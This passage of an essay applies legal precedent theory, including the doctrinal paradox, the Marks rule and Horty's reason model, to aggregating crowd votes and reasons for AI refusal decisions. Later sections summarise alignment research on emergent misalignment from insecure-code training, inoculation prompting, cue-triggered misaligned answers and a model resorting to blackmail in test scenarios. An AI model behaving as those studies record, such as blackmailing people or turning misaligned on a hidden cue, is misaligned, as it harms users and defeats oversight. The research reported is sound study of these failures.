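Lawyers can reply that a ratio doesn't have to be what moved the judge. The judges in the case of the snail in the ginger beer may have felt sorry for the woman who fell ill, but later courts didn't need to find out. Once judges publish a reason, people can plan around it and cite it in court. In the next case, the judges must apply the reason, distinguish the earlier case or explain why they have changed their minds. Lower courts could apply the reason the majority gave in *Trump v. Wilcox*, for example, without knowing what had moved any of the justices.

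This reply explains why a judge's mistaken account of their own thinking can still be good law, but it doesn't make the account a reliable guide to what the judge will do next. A judge who rules for an injured customer out of sympathy, but writes about the manufacturer's duty of care, may look hard for a way to distinguish the next case if that customer is less appealing. The published reason constrains the judge because other judges and the losing side can then cite it and demand a justification for the difference.

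An annotator who writes a rationale makes no such commitment. The annotator may never see a similar case, and nobody will quote the rationale back to them if one comes up. Other annotators don't have to follow it or explain why they disagree. The rationale can guide later decisions only as evidence of what moved its writer, so the findings about mistaken and invented explanations apply fully to it.

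To get a commitment from voters, the developer would have to tell them beforehand that their reason will decide other requests, show them some of those requests, and let them revise the reason. A voter who ticks "lack of consent was enough by itself" would then see the school friend's request and learn that the answer means refusing it. If the voter accepts this, they have agreed to a rule for both requests, whatever caused the original vote. If they object, the stated reason was too broad. For annotation, Wu similarly recommends that people set out their criteria before they commit to a choice.

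Questioning voters this way may also influence them. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had received a swapped face favoured it in later choices, and others in which reversed answers to political questions shifted how people intended to vote. A reason invented to fill in a form could likewise start to guide a voter's later decisions. Future votes would then be more consistent, but partly because of the developer's choice of wording.

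The developer could make the commitment instead, by publishing a reason for the vote and promising to apply it to later requests. Users could then object if the assistant refused to give out a former partner's address but shared an old school friend's without explaining the difference. They would be holding the developer to its own reason, which might not be a reason any of the voters had.

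## Whether a group's verdict has one reason

A developer who publishes a reason for the crowd's vote assumes that the crowd had one. Suppose three people voted on the request for the former partner's address. Ana voted to refuse only because the former partner had not consented (r1). Boris voted to refuse only because of the history of conflict (r2). Clara voted to help because she thought neither ground outweighed the public address and the court papers. All three report their reasons accurately, and all agree that the assistant should refuse only if at least one of the two grounds is enough by itself.

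| Voter | Is lack of consent enough? | Is the history of conflict enough? | What should the assistant do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Boris | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Clara | No | No | Help |
| Majority | No | No | Refuse |

Refusal wins by two votes to one, but each reason for refusing loses by two to one.

### The doctrinal paradox

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court with the same pattern of votes in *Unpacking the Court* (1986). A convicted defendant appeals to three judges on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. One judge accepts only the complaint about the confession, another accepts only the complaint about the jury, and the third rejects both. Two judges therefore want to reverse the conviction. But if the court votes on each complaint separately, both fail and the conviction stands.

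Legal scholars use the term "doctrinal paradox" for this conflict between the two ways of counting. Kornhauser and Sager thought it unfair to keep the defendant in prison merely because two judges disagreed about what was wrong with the trial. They also saw an argument for voting on each ground, since a court that agrees on its reasons can more easily treat similar cases alike.

A group can reach a unanimous verdict without a majority agreeing on any reason for it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three vote against the sacrifice, although two of the three accept each point. Likewise, if Clara had refused because the user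 sounded angry, the vote to refuse would have been unanimous, but none of the three reasons would have had a majority.

The test that used two altered versions of the request also fails when a group splits like this. Without the history of conflict, only Ana refuses, so the majority helps. If the former partner consents, only Boris refuses, so the majority still helps. The developer would conclude that only the two grounds together outweigh the public address and the court papers. This rule correctly predicts how the crowd votes on the three requests, but all three voters reject it as a reason.

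### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They assume that each person is rational in three respects: they take a position on every statement, never accept both a statement and its negation, and accept whatever follows logically from their other judgments. They then ask for a procedure that turns these judgments into a group's judgments and meets four demands:

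- It works for every possible combination of rational individual views (universal domain).
- It gives everyone's judgments the same weight (anonymity).
- It treats every statement in the same way, so that two statements with the same supporters are both accepted or both rejected (systematicity).
- The group's judgments are as rational as each person's. They are complete, consistent and deductively closed, which means that they include whatever follows from them.

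No procedure can meet all four conditions. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, the combination of the two, and the negation of that combination.

The three voters show why. Exactly two of them support each of the statements "lack of consent is not enough", "the history of conflict is not enough" and "the assistant should refuse". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three or reject all three, and either way its judgments are contradictory. If it accepts them, it refuses the request while denying that either ground is enough to refuse. If it rejects them, it must hold that each ground is enough to refuse and also that the assistant should help.

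A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the demands. It gives up universal domain if it relies on discussion to bring people's views closer. With an odd number of voters, majority voting gives consistent results whenever the voters can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Ana, Boris and Clara can't form such a line. Ana must stand at one end, because only she thinks lack of consent is enough, and Boris must stand at the other, because only he thinks conflict is enough. That puts Clara between two people who both disagree with her about refusing.

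Letting one person decide gives up anonymity. A milder version gives some people more say than others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that copyright holders might have a veto when a majority wants an AI system to copy their work. People could have a similar veto when others want their addresses, though a developer would have to justify this.

A group can also give up completeness by accepting only statements that a supermajority supports. List and Pettit report that when there are three questions, requiring more than two-thirds of the votes guarantees that the group never accepts both a statement and its negation. But two votes out of three is not more than two-thirds, so this crowd would have no verdict.

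List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is the most disputable demand. A group may have good grounds for treating a question about reasons differently from a question about what to do.

### Four ways to handle the votes

A developer who has all three voters' answers could handle them in any of these ways:

| Method | Result for the former partner's request | Demand it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
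| Vote on the reasons and derive the verdict | Help | Systematicity |
| Vote on the verdict and record both reasons | Refuse, with no group view on whether either reason is enough | Systematicity and completeness |
| Credit only what the winning voters share | Refuse, because both grounds are present | Systematicity and completeness |
| Keep each voter's reasons separate and count votes on every question | Refuse, although the majority rejects each reason | Deductive closure |

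Voting on the reasons gives the developer a group position to apply to later cases, but it overrides voters who agreed on what to do. In the version where Clara refuses because the user sounded angry, the assistant would help even though all three voters told it not to. The method also requires agreement on which statements are the reasons. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A voter may be more certain that the assistant should refuse than that any general claim about consent is true.

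Recording both reasons accurately reflects the verdict and the disagreement behind it, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when only one reason applies. If the developer treats each reason as sufficient, the assistant will refuse some requests for Ana's reason and others for Boris's, even though a majority rejects each reason.

Ana's view implies that the assistant should refuse when both grounds are present, because adding a history of conflict doesn't weaken the case for refusing. Boris's view implies the same. Relying only on this shared conclusion covers the same eight combinations as the result model, so the developer gains nothing by asking for reasons.

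Keeping the reasons separate gives the developer more information. Kornhauser and Sager describe a court whose three judges have different theories of free speech. One pair of judges upholds a ban on misleading advertisements, another pair strikes down a ban on leaflets in public places, and a third pair strikes down a ban on companies campaigning in referendums. No theory has a majority, but the court will decide each case the same way if it comes up again, and anyone who knows the three theories can predict the result. Kornhauser and Sager call such a court consistent but warn that it may not be coherent, since its decisions may not follow from any unified set of principles.

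A developer could similarly apply each voter's reasons to a new request and count the results. If a request matches the former partner's except that there is no history of conflict, Ana's reasons lead to refusing and the other two voters' reasons lead to helping, so the assistant should help. The verdict alone would not have settled this. Clara's reasons count here even though she lost the original vote. The method may still give no answer if the developer knows too little about the voters' reasons. For the old school friend's request, the developer knows Ana's answer but not whether Boris or Clara thinks lack of consent outweighs a public address when there are no court papers.

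Rich and Knowlton (2025) argue in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* that courts already keep both kinds of vote. The vote on the outcome decides who wins, and majorities on particular legal questions guide later cases, even if the two are inconsistent. This works partly because the outcome directly affects only the parties. An AI assistant, however, may receive the same request from many users. If the developer used the votes on reasons to guide later cases, the assistant would refuse the first user and then help the next one who made the same request. To avoid this, the developer would have to apply the verdict to repeated requests and count votes afresh for different ones.

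In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges discuss questions such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, then vote on which method to use. A crowd could do this too, but it should choose the method before seeing the votes. Otherwise Ana and Boris could vote to count verdicts and Clara to count reasons, and the vote on method would merely repeat the original one.

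### The Marks rule

Sometimes a majority of the judges agree on the result but no majority agrees on the reasons. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the holding of such a decision is the position of the judges who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds".

The defendants in *Marks* had transported allegedly obscene material before the Court made obscenity easier to prove in 1973. They wanted to be judged by an earlier test, from an opinion that only three Justices had supported in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966). Those three would have protected any work unless, among other things, it was utterly without social value. Two others had supported the result because they thought the Constitution protected all such works. Any work protected under the three Justices' test would therefore have had five votes, so the Court treated their test as the law.

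The rule works the same way if one voter's position contains another's. Suppose Boris thought lack of consent justified refusing only when there was also a history of conflict. Ana would refuse every request that Boris refused on that ground, and others too. Boris's position would be narrower, and it would have two votes whenever both grounds were present.

Rich and Knowlton give a larger example with nine judges. Four say that a law requires more money for hospitals serving large populations, two say that it requires more for all hospitals, and three say that it requires no increase. The four judges' narrower position governs because the two also accept its result for those hospitals. The court leaves the question of more money for other hospitals to a later case.

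In the original vote, neither position contains the other. Ana would refuse the school friend's request, which involves no conflict. Boris would refuse a request about a former partner who had fought with the user but now consented to share a public address. Neither one's stated reason justifies refusing both requests, so there is no narrowest ground.

The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can't Agree?* (2018) describes two ways courts have dealt with this. Some look for reasoning that the winning judges share, and if one opinion isn't a logical subset of another, they treat only the specific result as binding. Others choose the opinion with the least far-reaching result, even if it shares no reasoning with the rest. A developer using the second approach might decide that quarrels are rarer than missing consent and so credit Boris's reason, although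 Ana and Clara both reject it.

Something similar happened after *Freeman v. United States*, a case about whether prisoners who had agreed to a particular sentence could benefit when the sentencing guidelines became more lenient. Four Justices said prisoners could benefit whenever the old guidelines had shaped the sentence. Justice Sotomayor said they could benefit only if the agreement expressly relied on the guidelines. Most federal appeal courts followed Sotomayor's opinion, although the other eight Justices had disagreed with her approach.

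### Judicial doubts about the rule

The Supreme Court has acknowledged that the *Marks* rule is easier to state than to apply. The Court had a chance to clarify the rule in *Hughes v. United States* (2018), in which a prisoner had lost under Sotomayor's test. At the hearing, Justice Alito imagined friends choosing a film. Four want a romantic comedy, two want a romantic comedy in French, and four want a mystery. He doubted that the two who want a French film are simply a subset of those who want a romantic comedy. They might prefer a mystery to a comedy in English. According to SCOTUSblog, a majority agreed on how to read the sentencing law, so the Court found it unnecessary to explain the *Marks* rule.

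Two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana*, the Justices discussed a decision that was an instance of the doctrinal paradox. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), five Justices thought the Sixth Amendment required unanimous juries, and eight thought it applied to state and federal courts in the same way. Those two positions imply that state juries must be unanimous. But the Court upheld convictions by divided state juries, because Justice Powell thought the amendment required unanimity only in federal courts.

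In a part of the *Ramos* opinion that only two colleagues joined, Justice Gorsuch wrote that *Apodaca* had no controlling opinion. He argued that a single Justice can't bind the Court to a view it has already rejected. The dissenters replied that *Apodaca*'s result should still bind. They described that result as the rule that a challenge to a state-court conviction fails if at least ten of the twelve jurors voted to convict. Gorsuch objected that the limit to state courts came from Justice Powell's reasoning, not the result. His objection is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a bare outcome, because even a short description of what a case decided may include one judge's reason.

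Lower courts have also taken different approaches to split decisions. *Questioning Marks* (Williams, 2017) identifies three: looking for an implicit consensus among the winning judges, following the judge who supplied the fifth vote, and counting votes issue by issue. The last approach can include dissenters. In the former partner's case, it would include Clara and establish that neither ground is enough by itself. Looking only for consensus between Ana and Boris would establish that both grounds together are enough. Williams proposes treating these split decisions as incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a result without sharing a deeper reason for it.

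### Merged labels and pooled principles

Developers face the same choice when they combine annotators' judgments. Halpern (2026) points out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators really disagree, training a reward model partly aggregates their preferences. Taking a majority vote on each label separately can also create contradictions that no annotator made. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which one majority thinks an answer is safe, another thinks it is helpful, and a third thinks the model should not give it.

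Suppose a developer looks for principles in the three voters' merged labels. The voters judge the original request, the version without conflict and the version in which the former partner consents, each following their own reason. This produces nine votes and three majority labels. The table shows how many votes and how many labels each principle predicts correctly.

| Principle | Majority labels (3) | All votes (9) | Ana (3) | Boris (3) | Clara (3) |
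| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse if there is no consent | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse if there is a history of conflict | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Always help | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Refuse only if both grounds are present | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The only principle that nobody holds predicts the majority labels perfectly. It also predicts the nine pooled votes better than the other principles do, so keeping every vote isn't enough if the developer ignores who cast it. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks principles by how well they predict choices, so it would rank this one first on either set of data. The developer can see that Ana, Boris and Clara each follow a different simple rule only by looking at their columns separately.

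The false principle does no harm if the developer only wants to predict this crowd's majority on these three requests. It could mislead a developer who published it as the crowd's reason or applied it to a different group. For example, if two more people like Ana joined, the majority would refuse whenever there was no consent, and the conflict would no longer matter.

### Majority links in a moral graph

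The majority judgments behind the links in a moral graph can also conflict. Suppose the three voters compare values cards about consent, safety and access to the courts, and rank them from wisest to least wise:

- Ana: consent, safety, courts
- Boris: safety, courts, consent
- Clara: courts, consent, safety

One majority ranks consent above safety, another ranks safety above courts, and a third ranks courts above consent. These majority rankings form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent.

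The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that courts are prone to cycles like this when judges rank competing legal rationales. Kornhauser and Sager replied that judges don't vote on rationales in pairs. Each judge chooses the best outcome for the case, and the same judges will produce the same majority outcome. Their reply doesn't apply to a moral graph, which is built from pairwise comparisons. Cycles were rare in the trial of the method, but each participant judged only a few links, and the graph doesn't show whether the same people would have supported a whole chain of links.

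Such a chain can raise a card's PageRank score even if few people accept every step. Ana and Boris might judge a card about safety wiser than one about courts, while Boris and Clara judge a card about legal advice wiser than the one about safety. Both links raise the legal advice card's score, but only Boris supports both. To find out whether a majority considers the legal advice card wiser than the courts card, an auditor would need the individual judgments or a new vote.

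### Datasets that keep labels and reasons

A developer who keeps each person's verdict and reason can later compute a majority label, try another way of combining the votes, or check whether people who agreed on the outcome had the same reason. None of this is possible with only the merged label. Keeping the comments without recording who wrote them helps little more, because the developer can't match a reason to the same person's votes on other requests.

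Some of the datasets already described contain much of this information. Annotators in the study by de Langis and colleagues picked a reason from a menu, while *DesignPref* and Community Alignment include written explanations for some choices.

These explanations can show that two people chose the same reply for different reasons. They are less likely to show whether either reason would have been enough on its own, because a menu choice or short comment doesn't require the annotator to say so. For the former partner's request, the developer would need to store each voter's answer to that question with the vote, including answers from people who voted to help, like Clara.

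## How far a case extends under the reason it is credited with

Suppose the developer stores each voter's answer and finds that most of those who voted to refuse the former partner's request thought lack of consent was enough by itself. If the developer credits the vote with that reason, the vote settles more requests than its outcome alone would. John Horty, who formally defined the result model, developed a second model for working out how many more.

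### The reason model

Horty drew on the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, who argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that precedents don't create rules the way statutes do. If they did, it would be hard to explain why later courts may distinguish them. On Lamond's account, a court judges where the balance of reasons lies on the facts before it, and later courts must treat that judgment as correct.

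Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, asked how decisions in particular cases can constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom. His reason model, as Mullins sets it out, records three things about a decided case: its facts X, its outcome, and the court's reason R, a set of factors that favoured the outcome. For an unexplained vote, R is whatever reason the developer credits. The case then ranks sets of factors. A set V on the winning side outranks a set U on the losing side if

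R ⊆ V and U ⊆ Against(X).

Any set of factors that includes the whole credited reason outranks any set made up only of factors that lost in the decided case. A later court may decide a new case either way, and for any reason present in its facts, as long as its decision doesn't reverse a ranking that earlier cases established.

If the developer attributes the former partner's vote to lack of consent (r1), then r1 outranks the public address (h1) and the court papers (h2), both separately and together. Helping with the old school friend's request would mean ranking h1 above r1, so the assistant must refuse. If the developer instead attributes the vote to the history of conflict (r2), the vote doesn't establish how r1 ranks against anything, and the assistant may help.

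The model also limits the reasons a later decision can use. Suppose a new request matches the former partner's but comes with a court order for disclosure (h3). The assistant may help, because h3 was not among the factors outweighed in the earlier case, but its reason must include the order. It can't help just because the address is public, since that factor was already outweighed. Mullins gives the example of an airline that lawfully refused to carry a crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was leashed or caged. A passenger with a leashed assistance dog can still win because the dog is an assistance animal, but not merely because it is leashed.

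Rankings from several votes accumulate. The vote to help serve papers on a witness, which ruled out the consent reading of the former partner's vote, ranks h1 and h2 together above r1. The reason for the witness vote also matters. If the public address was enough by itself, h1 alone outranks r1, and the assistant must help the user who wants the school friend's address. If the court papers were decisive, whether to help that user is still undecided.

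### Counting the requests

When the former partner's vote is the only one on record, the reason model requires refusal whenever a new request has every factor in the credited reason and lacks h3, the only factor for helping that was absent from the decided case. If the reason has k factors, the other 5−k factors can each be present or absent, so the reason settles 2^(5−k) of the 64 possible requests.

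| Credited reason | Must be present | Must be absent | Free to vary | Requests settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r1 and r2 together, as in the result model | r1, r2 | h3 | r3, h1, h2 | 2³ = 8 |
| r1 | r1 | h3 | r2, r3, h1, h2 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| r2 | r2 | h3 | r1, r3, h1, h2 | 2⁴ = 16 |

Each factor the developer adds to the reason halves the number of requests it settles. Reason r1 on its own settles every request that r1 and r2 together settle, plus eight that involve no history of conflict. Mullins likewise says that a ratio listing more facts constrains later courts less, because fewer new cases contain them all.

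Now suppose the developer knows that the reason was either r1 or r2, but not which. A request that is settled on both readings must contain both factors and lack h3, which leaves 8 requests. The number settled on at least one reading is 16 + 16 − 8 = 24, because the two sets of 16 share those 8. The other 16 are doubtful: lack of consent would settle half of them, and a history of conflict the other half. (If the voters thought either ground was enough by itself, the vote would settle all 24 and none would be in doubt.)

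A developer who relies only on what both readings support settles the same 8 requests as the result model, because r1 and r2 are the only factors in the case that favoured refusing. Suppose the user had also planned to go to the address tonight (r3), and the developer knew that this had played no part in the vote. The result model would then require all three factors and settle only 4 requests. Knowing that r3 played no part would let the developer ignore it and still settle 8, even without knowing which of the other two grounds was decisive.

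These counts give every combination of factors equal weight, but some combinations are far more common than others. If 90% of requests lacked consent, 10% involved a history of conflict and 2% came with a court order, independently of one another, then crediting r1 would settle about 88% of all requests, crediting r2 about 10%, and crediting both together about 9%. Crediting r1 would therefore settle about nine times as many requests as crediting r2, even though each settles 16 combinations. All 64 combinations involve home addresses, so a developer who describes the information more generally, as on Stone's ladder, would extend the vote to requests outside the table.

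### Errors from the wrong reason

When Liu and colleagues translate the reason model into the language of classifiers, they replace the decided case with a smaller one that contains only the credited reason and the factors on the losing side. A developer who credits the former partner's vote with r1 therefore in effect records a vote to refuse a request that has r1, h1 and h2 but no history of conflict. The crowd never voted on that request, and if it would have voted to help, the developer has recorded a precedent that contradicts the crowd's judgment.

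The next table compares the requests that a vote should settle, given the operative reason, with those it does settle under the credited one.

| Operative reason | Credited reason | Correctly settled | Wrongly settled | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r2 | r1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| r1 and r2 together | r1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| r1 | r1 and r2 together | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| r1 | Either by itself | 16 | 8 | 0 |

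In the top row, the voters refused because of the history of conflict, but the developer credits lack of consent. The assistant then has to refuse the school friend's request, which the voters' reason did not settle. It may also help a user who wants a former partner's public address if the partner has consented, even though the two once fought and the voters' reason required refusal. The developer can't detect either mistake from the original vote, because both reasons explain it equally well.

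A reason that is too demanding leads only to missed cases, while one that is too easy to satisfy leads only to wrongly settled cases. Crediting the wrong factor leads to both kinds of error, so a developer who worries only that a reason may be too broad will overlook half of the errors in the top row.

Even the most demanding reason can settle too many requests if the list of factors is incomplete. Suppose the voters refused because the user sounded angry. With anger as a seventh factor, there are 128 possible requests, and a precedent based on r1 and r2 would settle 16 of them. In eight of those, the user is calm, and the voters' actual reason would not require refusal.

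### The same behaviour taught with different reasons

The calculations so far assume that someone applies the credited reason exactly. AI companies more often train a model on human judgments, and the model then has to generalise to new requests by itself. Several experiments have kept the behaviour in the training examples the same while changing the explanation that came with it.

The closest parallel to a precedent with two possible reasons is in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote two specifications, documents describing how a model should behave, with the same preferences about cheese. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on artificial documents discussing a different specification. They then trained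 both copies on identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

The copy that had read about affordability then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The one that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had read the documents but received no training on cheese showed these values less strongly, so the cheese examples contributed as well as the explanation. However, the models read many documents about the value, a much longer explanation than a voter's comment, so the experiment doesn't show that one sentence attached to a vote would have the same effect.

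A better-known comparison comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code that the user had not requested and was not warned about. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control condition from that study in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

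Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gave the model an innocent explanation for the code. Malice would explain insecure code that nobody wanted and would also apply to medical questions, whereas a teacher's request for examples explains the same code but has no bearing on medicine. The control changed what the user wanted as well as the reason for the behaviour. In legal terms, it changed the facts of the case, so it differs from giving two reasons for one vote.

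In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this effect into a training method. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it when the model is in use. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, and the instruction controlled which feature the model carried over.

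The content of the instruction mattered. In the insecure-code experiment, telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors reduced broad misalignment, but a similar instruction that mentioned writing code and not the errors didn't reduce it. Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. They think the legitimate purpose in the control condition worked the same way.

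Reasons can also help good behaviour spread to other cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values in its replies. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and the results were similar when the datasets were the same size.

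Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but the extra instructions may also have improved the replies in other ways. Their best dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, is similarly ambiguous. It worked as well as a set of scenarios 28 times its size, but the misconduct rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, better advice or both.

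Li and colleagues started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or many subrules, keeping the two expanded documents the same length. Both additions reduced misconduct by AI models. Explanations did more to stop the models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify something harmful, much as a court might choose a convenient reading of a precedent. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

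### Where a taught reason stops applying

A reason should also determine where a behaviour stops, but models are much less reliable about that. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. They then put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, which said that the purpose was legitimate and that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Misaligned answers rose to 7.1% on average. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message, so the message alone did not cause the increase. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

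GPT-4.1 had learned the broader behaviour despite the legitimate purpose. The purpose had made that behaviour depend on signs of a classroom, even in requests where there was no reason to write anything harmful. A person who understood the purpose as a reason would have seen that it didn't apply to those requests.

Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time when prompted with that instruction, and almost never without it. Models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time when prompted without it. Some of the models trained with the instruction also gave their name as Hitler when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected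 characters". The results varied greatly between training runs, and a different instruction produced a model that reacted only to very similar wording.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested putting an invented word in the training instructions. The model's misaligned behaviour depended more on the word itself than on the meaning of the sentence around it. It often still appeared when the instruction was negated or the invented word was replaced with English synonyms. Three instructions designed as cues raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 on one set of tests, and from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37 on another.

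Some conditions reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using replies it had written itself under the same instruction. Neither harmless nor opposite instructions later caused misalignment. The exact training instruction still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training replies. The advantage didn't carry over to every model they tested.

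Researchers had seen models apply instructions too widely before this work. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in some contexts. One piece asked for code without explanations in answers to specific Python questions. They measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it was relevant and how much its behaviour changed where it was not. Both measures had a maximum of 1.

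| Method | Improvement where relevant | Change where irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, plus reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| C3PO, the researchers' training method | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Asking the model to reason about relevance made it more cautious even when the feedback was relevant. C3PO instead used examples to teach the model where the feedback applied. GPT-4 wrote some requests that the feedback covered and others that only looked similar, such as a question about whether Python or Julia was more popular for language processing. C3PO then trained the model to follow the feedback on the relevant requests and keep its original answers on the rest. A developer could use the former partner's request and the school friend's in the same way, but would first have to decide whether the reason for one covers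 the other.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, applied a similar idea to inoculation. Most of their training examples combined a wanted behaviour with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and in capitals. They kept the inoculating instruction for those examples, but gave the 5% that showed only the wanted behaviour various other instructions, including direct negations of the inoculating one. They repeated this second group until it made up a quarter of the training. Across six combinations of models and behaviours, the resulting models showed the unwanted behaviour without being explicitly asked less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted behaviour.

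When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put examples with the unwanted behaviour among the supposedly clean ones, that behaviour spread much more, but giving clean examples the inoculating instruction had little effect on its spread. A developer using this method should therefore give doubtful examples the instruction too, even if only a few clean ones remain without it.

### How far training resembles applying a precedent

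A set of training examples, like a line of decided cases, usually fits several generalisations, and a reason given with them can support one over the others. The cheese experiment is the clearest example of this. A value broad enough to connect cheese with transport also resembles the values cards that people applied to scenarios other than their own.

The resemblance is weaker at the boundaries. In the reason model, only the factors and their ranking matter, so an instruction and its negation could never have the same effect, but in trained models they sometimes do. A precedent also leaves most requests open, whereas a trained assistant gives some answer to every request. That answer doesn't show whether the training examples settled the matter or the model extrapolated.

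Training also does not guarantee the consistency that precedent requires. Liu and colleagues' classifiers must keep the same outcome when the case for it gets stronger, but a trained model may refuse a request and then help when someone adds another ground for refusing. A developer can test for this by having the assistant answer all 64 requests and comparing the 192 pairs that differ in a single factor. A pair breaks the rule if an extra ground for refusing changes "refuse" to "help", or if an extra ground for helping changes "help" to "refuse".

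A reason also takes effect differently in court than in training. A court applies a ratio by checking whether its conditions hold, and a losing party can challenge that check. Training adjusts a model's weights over thousands of examples, and on Tan and colleagues' account an instruction works by making some of those examples less surprising. A developer who trains an assistant on the former partner's vote and explains the vote by lack of consent can't assume that the assistant has adopted that reason. The school friend's request and the request about a consenting former partner would be good tests, because the candidate reasons lead to different verdicts on them.

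### Three rules for a doubtful reason

When a developer doesn't know whether r1 or r2 was decisive, the most cautious rule is to credit the vote with the most demanding reason that fits it, in this case r1 and r2 together. As long as the list of factors is complete, this rule never settles a request that the operative reason leaves open. The vote then settles only 8 of the 64 requests, and the developer has to decide the other 56 on some other basis. If the voters thought lack of consent was enough, the developer may unknowingly override them on 8 of those.

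Another rule is to weight each candidate reason by its probability. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the reason was r1 alone, 30% that it was r2 alone and 10% that it was the two together. The vote then requires refusal of the school friend's request with probability 0.6, and of the request about the consenting former partner with probability 0.3. If helping wrongly is c times as costly as refusing wrongly, and helping is right whenever the vote doesn't require refusal, the assistant should refuse when

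p > 1/(1 + c),

where p is the probability that the vote requires it.

| Cost of helping wrongly, relative to refusing wrongly | Refuse if p is above | School friend | Consenting former partner | Requests refused because of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 0.67 | Help | Help | 8 |
| Equal | 0.50 | Refuse | Help | 16 |
| Four times | 0.20 | Refuse | Refuse | 24 |

With the same beliefs about the voters, the assistant may refuse 8, 16 or 24 requests, depending on how serious the developer considers each kind of mistake. In the bottom row, it refuses as if either ground were enough by itself, which the developer is certain the voters didn't believe. That policy may still be a sensible precaution, but the developer could not honestly present it as the crowd's reason. The probabilities are also hard to obtain, because the vote fits both readings equally well. Since many users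 will send the same kind of request, a wrong guess about the reason leads to the same mistake every time, and the errors don't average out.

*From Weights to Words* uses a more gradual form of weighting. Its preference model uses a person's choices to estimate how much each consideration matters to them, then pulls the estimates towards the reasons the person has confirmed. The method puts the model's inferences in ordinary words, and people can contest them. A setting controls how strongly confirmed reasons pull the estimates, so a confirmed reason counts as evidence that further choices can outweigh. In the reason model, by contrast, a credited reason fixes a ranking that later decisions must respect.

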